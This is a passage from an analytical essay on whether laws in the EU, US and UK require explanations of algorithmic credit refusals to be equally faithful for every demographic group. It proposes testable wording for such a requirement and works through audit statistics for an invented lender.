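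The article does not expressly require accuracy, although an explanation that named the wrong main elements could hardly be meaningful. It does not specify how much a lender may leave out, either. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues paraphrase the article as also covering the decision's "main parameters" and the related input data, but the text they quote mentions neither. An applicant who wants to know every input will therefore find more support in the CJEU's reading of the GDPR.

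The EU amended the Act in 2026, moving the main deadline for Annex III systems back 16 months to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The obligations remain, and Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that legislators only gained more time.

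The delay covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. It is less certain whether the delay also affects Article 86. That article is in a separate chapter on enforcement, so postponing the technical requirements need not postpone it, but it applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A person refused credit today would be safer relying on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

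### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons for the refusal, or to tell them how to get those reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, explained in a 2022 circular how this applies to complex algorithms. The circular (Federal Register, 2022) quotes the official interpretation of Regulation B, which requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders may not leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant would not see its connection with creditworthiness. The CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a model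 that is too opaque for them to give accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to check.

Under these rules, the letter telling Ana that her income was too low for her debt would be unlawful, because it omits her address. But under the official interpretation, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a letter that listed "income, debt, address" could be enough. Ana would not learn that her address had lowered her score by 12 points, or that it counted against her only because she owed more than £10,000.

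Letters that meet this low minimum can all be accurate and still be more useful to some people than to others. Someone outside Northside who reads "income, debt" can easily guess what to change. Ana cannot tell from her list whether paying off debt would help or whether her address rules her out. Most people with a list like hers belong to group B, so letters in this form would be less useful to that group.

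In May 2025, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the circular, along with a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use for these letters. The CFPB gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) interprets the withdrawal as a pause for review, not a rejection of what each document says.

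The withdrawal did not change the duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The best-known point about sample forms, that a lender may not simply tick the closest reason on the list, is also in the regulation's appendix. But enforcement has become less likely. The CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritize cases based on the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal regulators keep their own powers.

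### Does a truthful explanation have to be equally truthful for everyone?

Official guidance offers little more on equality than the legislation does. The closest match by name is the "fairness explanation", one of six types in *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It explains how an organisation keeps its decisions fair, covering matters such as representative data, hidden proxies and the organisation's chosen fairness criterion. It is therefore closer to using explanations to show that a model is fair than to making the explanations themselves fair.

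Another of the six types, the "rationale explanation", gives the reasons for a decision. The ICO suggests that organisations ask whether their explanation tools provide "meaningful and accurate information" about the system's logic. It also advises them to adapt the detail and language to the audience, especially for children and vulnerable groups. Following this advice would probably make an organisation's explanations more equal, but the ICO does not suggest comparing the accuracy of explanations between groups. Parliament has rewritten the UK's rules on automated decisions since the guidance first appeared, so organisations should check its references to the law.

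The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles of explainable AI in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, make them understandable to the intended audience, ensure that they correctly reflect how it produced the output, and operate only within the limits of its design. The second and third principles correspond to intelligibility and fidelity, but none of the four is about equality between groups.

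Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues go further. They list five technical qualities of a good explanation: simplicity, fidelity, accuracy, robustness (similar cases get similar explanations) and homogeneity. Homogeneity concerns how fidelity varies between groups, and they cite Balagopalan and colleagues' measurements of it. They also derive five legal qualities from EU law:

- **Normativity:** the explanation contains what the applicable laws require.
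- **Purposefulness:** it serves the aims of those laws, such as allowing people to contest decisions.
- **Truthfulness:** it is accurate and complete.
- **Intelligibility:** people can understand it.
- **Accessibility:** people can easily obtain it.

They then connect the two lists by arguing that EU law requires truthfulness, and that truthfulness requires fidelity and homogeneity, among other technical qualities. If this is right, a lender whose explanations are less faithful for group B breaches a legal requirement even though no article mentions groups.

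The argument for this step is weak. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues write that a correct explanation requires the technical qualities, but whether Ana's explanation is correct does not depend on anyone else's. Fidelity can be equally low for both groups, or high for both but unequal. Truthfulness guarantees homogeneity only when every explanation is correct, since the method is then equally accurate for each group.

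Another of their links could even mislead a lender. They measure the "accuracy" of an explanation by how well it predicts real outcomes, such as whether people repay, but the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", including its mistakes.

The mapping is more convincing as advice. A lender with an opaque model cannot make every explanation exact, so it has to decide which errors to tolerate. It cannot claim from an average fidelity figure that its explanations are truthful for the worst-served group. Checking each group separately is a sensible way to find out whether individuals' rights are at risk. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call their two lists ambitious and idealistic, and they do not say how large a gap in fidelity between groups the law would allow.

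### Could discrimination law fill the gap?

ECOA bans discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age in "any aspect of a credit transaction", which plausibly includes the letter that explains a refusal. The history of the duty to give reasons supports this reading. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a 1976 Senate report that called the duty "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation". The senators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Explanations that were less accurate for the people most at risk of discrimination would defeat that purpose.

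How far the argument applies depends on why the explanations differ. If the lender deliberately sent the full calculation to group A and only a list of factors to group B, that would be disparate treatment, the US term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It would probably be unlawful even though both letters met Regulation B's minimum.

Now suppose that applicants who use the lender's app get the full calculation and those who apply on paper get the list. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B use the app, group A is twice as likely to get the better explanation, although the lender never considered anyone's group. A challenge would have to rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a policy can be unlawful if it has discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, whatever the lender intended. Most of the fidelity gaps that researchers have measured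 are also unintended effects, since LIME and similar methods are not designed to serve one group worse.

That route has narrowed sharply. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that a 2026 rule deleted the "effects test", which had been in Regulation B since 1977. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's summary, lists two other changes, to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons.

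The CFPB now says that ECOA itself does not cover disparate impact, but Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued to overturn the changes. The NCLC, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

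State law may still offer a legal basis for requiring fair explanations. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The EU's ban on indirect discrimination works similarly. It makes a neutral practice unlawful if the practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage without an objective justification, and it applies to services offered to the public.

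No court appears to have decided whether either doctrine applies to explanations. A claimant would first have to persuade a judge that a worse explanation is a disadvantage in itself, even if the refusal was correct. The invented lender's standard letter would make a good test case, because the reason it gives, low income relative to debt, is false for 21% of those refused in group A and 50% of those refused in group B.

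The lender would then try to justify the letter, but it could hardly succeed, because it has an exact formula that it could send at almost no cost. A lender that uses a neural network could argue more plausibly that no explanation method is perfect. But the claimant could reply that another method would have been fairer, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that the fidelity gap for a single model can depend heavily on the method.

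Public authorities in the EU are more exposed to such claims than private lenders. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues point out that authorities must treat people equally and give the real reasons for administrative decisions, even when an algorithm contributed to them. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against a Dutch government system that searched for benefit and tax fraud, because the state had not given enough information for people to understand or check how it worked. The ruling concerned a lack of information for everyone, but a court that already requires verifiable reasons would need a smaller legal step to rule against giving some people worse explanations than others.

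Anyone who can prove all this about the invented lender's letters could probably also challenge the Northside penalty, and winning that case might get Ana a loan. A separate claim about explanations matters most when the decisions themselves are lawful. One example is the lender that has dropped the penalty but still cites it in its letters. A challenge to its model would probably fail, but its letters give false reasons, mainly to group B.

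## How should the requirement be worded and tested?

None of the main laws on explanations sets a limit on how much worse one group's explanations may be than another's, so a regulator, a purchaser or the lender itself would have to write that rule. "Explanations shall be fair to all applicants" would not work as a rule, because nobody could show that a lender had broken it.

### Wording that a lender could fail

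The software engineering paper *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) lists ten properties of a well-written requirement for explanations, based on earlier literature, interviews with three developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. One is verifiability, which means that the requirement can be tested objectively, for example against a percentage or a time limit. Another is singularity, which means that it covers only one thing. The researchers criticise a requirement for explanations that make a mathematics app "easier to understand" because it does not specify which parts are hard, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check the result.

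None of the ten properties concerns equality between groups. Obaidi and colleagues also left out correctness, because wording alone cannot show whether a requirement meets people's actual needs.

Other work also treats explanation quality as something a customer can specify. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) divides explainability into numbered requirements, for example that a system can produce an explanation and adapt the explanation's timing and scope. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) has a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, and lists properties such as completeness and depth. It has no heading on differences between groups.

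The three requirements on explanations could be worded as follows. The figures are only examples.

| Requirement | Too vague to fail | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Explanations shall be accurate. | The explanation implies the lender's actual decision for at least 90% of refused applicants. |
| Transparency | Explanations shall be open about what they omit. | Every letter names each input that could have reversed the refusal if it alone had changed. |
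| Fairness | Explanations shall be equally good for everyone. | No listed group's fidelity is more than 3 points below another's. |

Ana's letter breaks the transparency rule because it omits her address. The fairness rule is just as easy to test, but it can make explanations worse.

### Equality, a minimum, or the best result for the worst-served group

Suppose a lender with an opaque model can choose between two explanation methods. Method X has a fidelity of 95% for group A and 88% for group B. Method Y has 86% for both. X fails the 3-point rule and Y passes. For every 1,000 people in each group, switching from X to Y would give wrong explanations to 90 more people in group A and 20 more in group B.

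| Standard | Rule | Method chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The groups' fidelities differ by at most 3 points. | Y |
| Minimum | Every group's fidelity is at least 87%. | X |
| Worst-served group | The lender uses the method with the highest fidelity for the group it serves worst. | X |

Balagopalan and colleagues call an explanation model fair if it has "equally high fidelity for all protected groups". This definition requires fidelity to be both equal and high, but their two gap measures test only whether it is equal, and Method Y gets a perfect score of zero on both.

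The other standards have weaknesses too. The result of a minimum standard depends on where someone sets the minimum, since both methods would pass at 85% and neither at 90%. A minimum also permits any gap between scores that meet it, such as 99% and 90%.

The worst-served-group standard depends on which methods the lender has tried. A lender that tried only one would pass automatically, even if that method's fidelity for group B were 60%. The standard also doesn't count fidelity for any other group. It would require replacing method X with one that had a fidelity of 88.1% for both groups, lowering group A's fidelity by 6.9 points to raise group B's by 0.1 points.

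### Is a gap bad in itself?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise levelling down, or reaching equality by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that the toolkits narrowed gaps partly by worsening results for the better-served group. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured a clearer case. A method that sets a separate threshold for each group reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both in the whole population and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that weights both outcomes equally, the loss was 5.7 points for the whole population and 3.2 points for the worst-off combination.

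Those results concern predictions, but explanations can get worse in the same way. When Artelt and Hammer equalised the effort two groups needed to follow advice, the median effort rose for both groups in every experiment with their main method.

Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. They argue that a change that benefits nobody cannot be an improvement in any respect. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the extreme example of a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. Someone who cared only about equality would prefer all three to drown.

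Larry Temkin and other philosophers reply that inequality can be bad in itself, even when removing it helps no one. Most who hold this view also value welfare, so they can consistently let two people survive. They can likewise judge method Y better than X in one respect but worse overall. Their reply shows that the gap under method X may be a real wrong, but not that the lender should switch to Y.

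People may also value equality for its effects, since unequal treatment can stigmatise a group. But levelling down can stigmatise too. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. The closure applied equally to Black and white residents, but it insulted Black residents. A lender that made group A's letters worse to avoid the expense of improving group B's would show a similar lack of concern for group B.

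The levelling-down objection assumes that group B gains nothing from worse explanations for group A, so it is weaker when people compete for something scarce. If a lender can afford only 40 loans, accurate letters help refused members of group A to reapply successfully and take loans that members of group B might have got. A limit on the gap in explanation quality makes more sense for university places or jobs than for medical treatment that everyone can receive. Even then, improving group B's explanations would be better than making group A's worse.

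The most defensible rule uses the minimum as the pass mark and the gap as a reason to investigate:

*In every listed group, explanations shall imply the actual decision for at least 90% of refused applicants. If fidelity differs between groups by more than 3 points, the lender shall publish the difference and show that no reasonably available method serves the worst-served group better.*

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose similar minimum rates for models' predictions and call the approach "levelling up". Methods X and Y would both fail this clause, so the lender would have to find a better method or use a model people can read.

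### An audit of the invented lender

Suppose the invented lender explains all its refusals with the £15,000 rule, and an auditor has to check those explanations against this clause. The auditor should choose the groups and measures before seeing any results. Here there are four groups: men in A, women in A, men in B and women in B. The audit covers only refused applicants, since they receive the letters. The three measures are fidelity, the share of letters that omit a decisive input, and the score on a short comprehension test.

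The next choice is who bears the burden of proof. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, describe a test that treats a system as fair unless the data show that a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. They add that a company's internal auditors might instead presume that a model is unfair, so that the data can support a conclusion that it is fair.

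A clause should require the lender to show that its explanations meet the standard. Suppose an audit of 100 people per group finds fidelities of 90% and 88%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the difference is not significant, but the true gap could still be large. If a lender could pass by finding no significant difference, it would have a reason to keep its audits small. A lender should pass a 90% minimum only if the whole confidence interval for each group's fidelity is above 90%.

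The auditor can then calculate how many people the audit needs. Fidelity is a proportion, so for two groups of equal size the formula from Singh and colleagues becomes

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₁ − F₂ − tolerance)²

F₁ and F₂ are the fidelities the auditor expects. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists). To tell 90% from 87% with no tolerance, the audit needs 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770 people per group.

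| Aim of the audit | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a gap between 95% and 80% | 73 |
| Detect a gap between 90% and 87% | 1,770 |
| Show that the gap between 90% and 87% exceeds a tolerance of 2 points | 15,900 |
| Show that a group with 93% fidelity meets a minimum of 90% | About 700 |

Testing a minimum requires a smaller sample than testing for a small gap because the auditor compares each group with a fixed number instead of another estimate. The lender refuses 24% of group A and 40% of group B, so it would take about 7,400 applications from group A and 4,400 from group B to produce 1,770 refusals in each. Singh and colleagues also show how to divide a sample between groups by taking more people from the group whose results vary more. For 90% and 87%, the best division would reduce the sample of 3,540 by only about 11 people.

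Before interpreting a gap, the auditor should find out how large a gap chance alone produces, for example by comparing random samples from the same group. If fidelity is 90%, two samples of 200 people will differ by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by more than 5.9 points in one comparison out of 20. Veldanda's study of language models lacked such a baseline.

Tomar shows how much a baseline can change the conclusion. When a fairness method narrowed a gap by race or sex, it made matters worse for some combination of race and sex in 69.9% of cases. Rerunning the ordinary model with a different random seed gave 55.0%, which makes the first figure less alarming. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so this baseline includes variation between samples as well as the randomness of the method.

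The auditor also has to allow for the number of tests. The four combinations of sex and group form six pairs, and comparing each pair on three measures makes 18 tests. If the tests were independent, an audit of a perfectly fair lender would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by 18 keeps this chance to at most 5%, but telling 90% from 87% then requires a larger sample, about 3,300 per group. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05/18, the next with 0.10/18 and so on. The audit reports every gap up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold.

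Finally, the auditor should publish each group's results. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a single figure for the gap does not show who gained and who lost. With 500 refused applicants from each of groups A and B, the auditor would expect roughly the following results.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity among refused applicants | 79% | 50% | 29 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 76% to 83% | 46% to 54% | 24 to 35 points |

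The lender clearly fails the minimum in both groups, and it cannot justify the gap when an exact calculation is available.

### Groups too small to judge

Few groups formed by combining attributes contain as many as 1,770 people. In Tomar's audit, which used large US census surveys, the median group defined by race and sex had 161 people in the test data. With two groups of that size and a fidelity of about 90% in one of them, an audit could reliably detect only fidelity gaps of about 11 percentage points or more.

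Research audits of explanations have the same problem. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combined groups because the samples were too small. Their test set for criminal defendants had about 615 people. Even if it had been split evenly between two racial groups, a single test set of that size could reliably reveal only gaps of about 8 points or more. The largest accuracy gap they measured between groups there with LIME was 2.4 points.

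*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) lists three reasons a test may find no disparity: there is none, the test examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The paper used synthetic data to audit models of 16 diseases for disparities across 15 patient characteristics. The number of diseases for which a characteristic showed a significant gap correlated at 0.56 with the size of the gap, and at 0.78 with the size of the gap divided by the smallest gap the audit could detect. Whether an audit reports a gap as significant thus depends partly on whether the group was large enough to test.

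*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a disparity must be for a test to detect it at each group size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score for the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. If fidelity is 95% in one group and 80% in another, with 200 people in each, a standard interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 21 points, so the score is about 9. With 20 people in each group, the interval includes zero, so the score is zero.

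Such a score keeps an auditor from treating noise as unfairness. But if the score decided whether a lender passed, small minorities would get the least protection, because almost any gap affecting them would score zero. An audit should list these groups as unresolved and publish the raw gap, its uncertainty interval and the number of people. The lender can then combine several years of data or sample more people from these groups.

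### The six-step workflow

Popoola and Sheppard propose a standard six-step audit of explanation fairness. They say steps 1 to 4 can be fully automated and are the minimum for any system in use. They recommend steps 5 and 6 for high-stakes decisions under regulatory scrutiny.

| Step | Result for the invented lender | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare decisions between groups | Finds the 16-point gap in approvals | Routine in research and in some legally required audits |
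| 2. Compare the content or quality of explanations | Depends on the measure | Research datasets |
| 3. Change only each person's group and compare explanations | Finds nothing | Research datasets |
| 4. Compare the cost of recourse | Depends on how the auditor measures cost | Research datasets |
| 5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on later or different data | Depends on how applicants change | The proposed measure still needs long-term data to validate it |
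| 6. Test whether people understand and can contest decisions | Requires participants from the affected groups | Separate studies, which seldom compare protected groups |

Researchers have tried most of the steps separately, but no published audit appears to have applied all six to a system in use. The workflow is a useful checklist, especially because it includes tests with real people. But it sets no tolerances, sample sizes or correction for multiple tests, so it isn't yet a standard that a lender could pass or fail.

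Step 3, the clearest example, treats any EDiff above zero as unfair. A model that gave group membership a negligible weight would fail, as would one whose SHAP estimates varied slightly by chance. The invented lender, whose EDiff is zero, would pass despite the Northside penalty.

Step 2 combines a test of the model's reasons (GPF-FAE) with tests of the quality of explanations (ΔVEF and GESD), so a report that the lender "failed step 2" doesn't show whether the problem is in the model's reasons or in the explanations. None of these measures directly tests whether explanations match the model's decisions equally often in each group, so the auditor should add that check before the later steps.

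The claim that steps 1 to 4 are fully automatable is also too strong. Software can do the calculations, but someone has to decide which applicants count as similar and which changes are feasible. Roy and colleagues show that a wrong choice of this kind can make a tool fail without warning. Their tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model caused the disparity. An automated audit of the invented lender could fail in the same way if nobody listed postcode as a proxy.

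### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Many lenders do not record applicants' race or religion, so an auditor may have to estimate group membership from other information. Errors in these estimates can shrink or enlarge the measured gap in fidelity between groups. For the £15,000 rule, the true fidelities among all applicants are 95% and 80%, a gap of 15 points. If an auditor guesses groups from surnames, is right for 80% of each group, and is equally likely to be wrong whether or not a person's explanation is accurate, the measured fidelities will be 92% and 83%, a gap of 9 points.

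If the auditor uses postcode instead, the guesses are again right for 80% of each group. But all the rule's errors concern Northside residents, so its fidelity appears to be 75% in Northside and 100% elsewhere, a gap of 25 points. Postcode is as accurate as the previous proxy, but it moves the estimate in the opposite direction because it is related to the errors the auditor is trying to measure.

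*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds a related problem in audits of decisions, where estimates based on guessed race mix the effects of several groups. Part of the distortion comes from assigning each person to a single group, but an auditor can instead keep the probabilities, such as a 70% chance of belonging to group B. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) compared the two methods on census records, estimating race from other details. Assigning people to their most likely group removed more than half the signal for one combination of racial disparities and about a tenth for another.

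An auditor can also calculate the range of results that the data allow. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does this for the fairness of decisions when group information and the model's data are in separate sources. Suppose the auditor of the £15,000 rule knows only that it is wrong for 250 of 2,000 applicants, half of whom belong to group B. Group B's fidelity could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. If census data also show that 800 of the 1,000 Northside applicants belong to group B, at most 200 of the errors can concern group A, so at least 50 must concern group B. Group B's fidelity is then between 75% and 95%, which is still too wide a range to show whether the lender meets a 90% minimum.

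Better data on applicants' groups would narrow this uncertainty. The lender could ask applicants to state their group voluntarily, or a trusted third party could hold that information and give the auditor only the totals. Some applicants will decline, and they may differ from those who answer, so the audit should report how many declined. New York City already requires this in published audits of automated hiring tools, according to Tomar. Those audits must also compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them, although employers may leave out categories with less than 2% of the data. An audit of explanations could report fidelity in the same format.

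A lender can protect applicants without knowing which groups they belong to, by checking each explanation against the decision it explains and resubmitting applications with one input changed.
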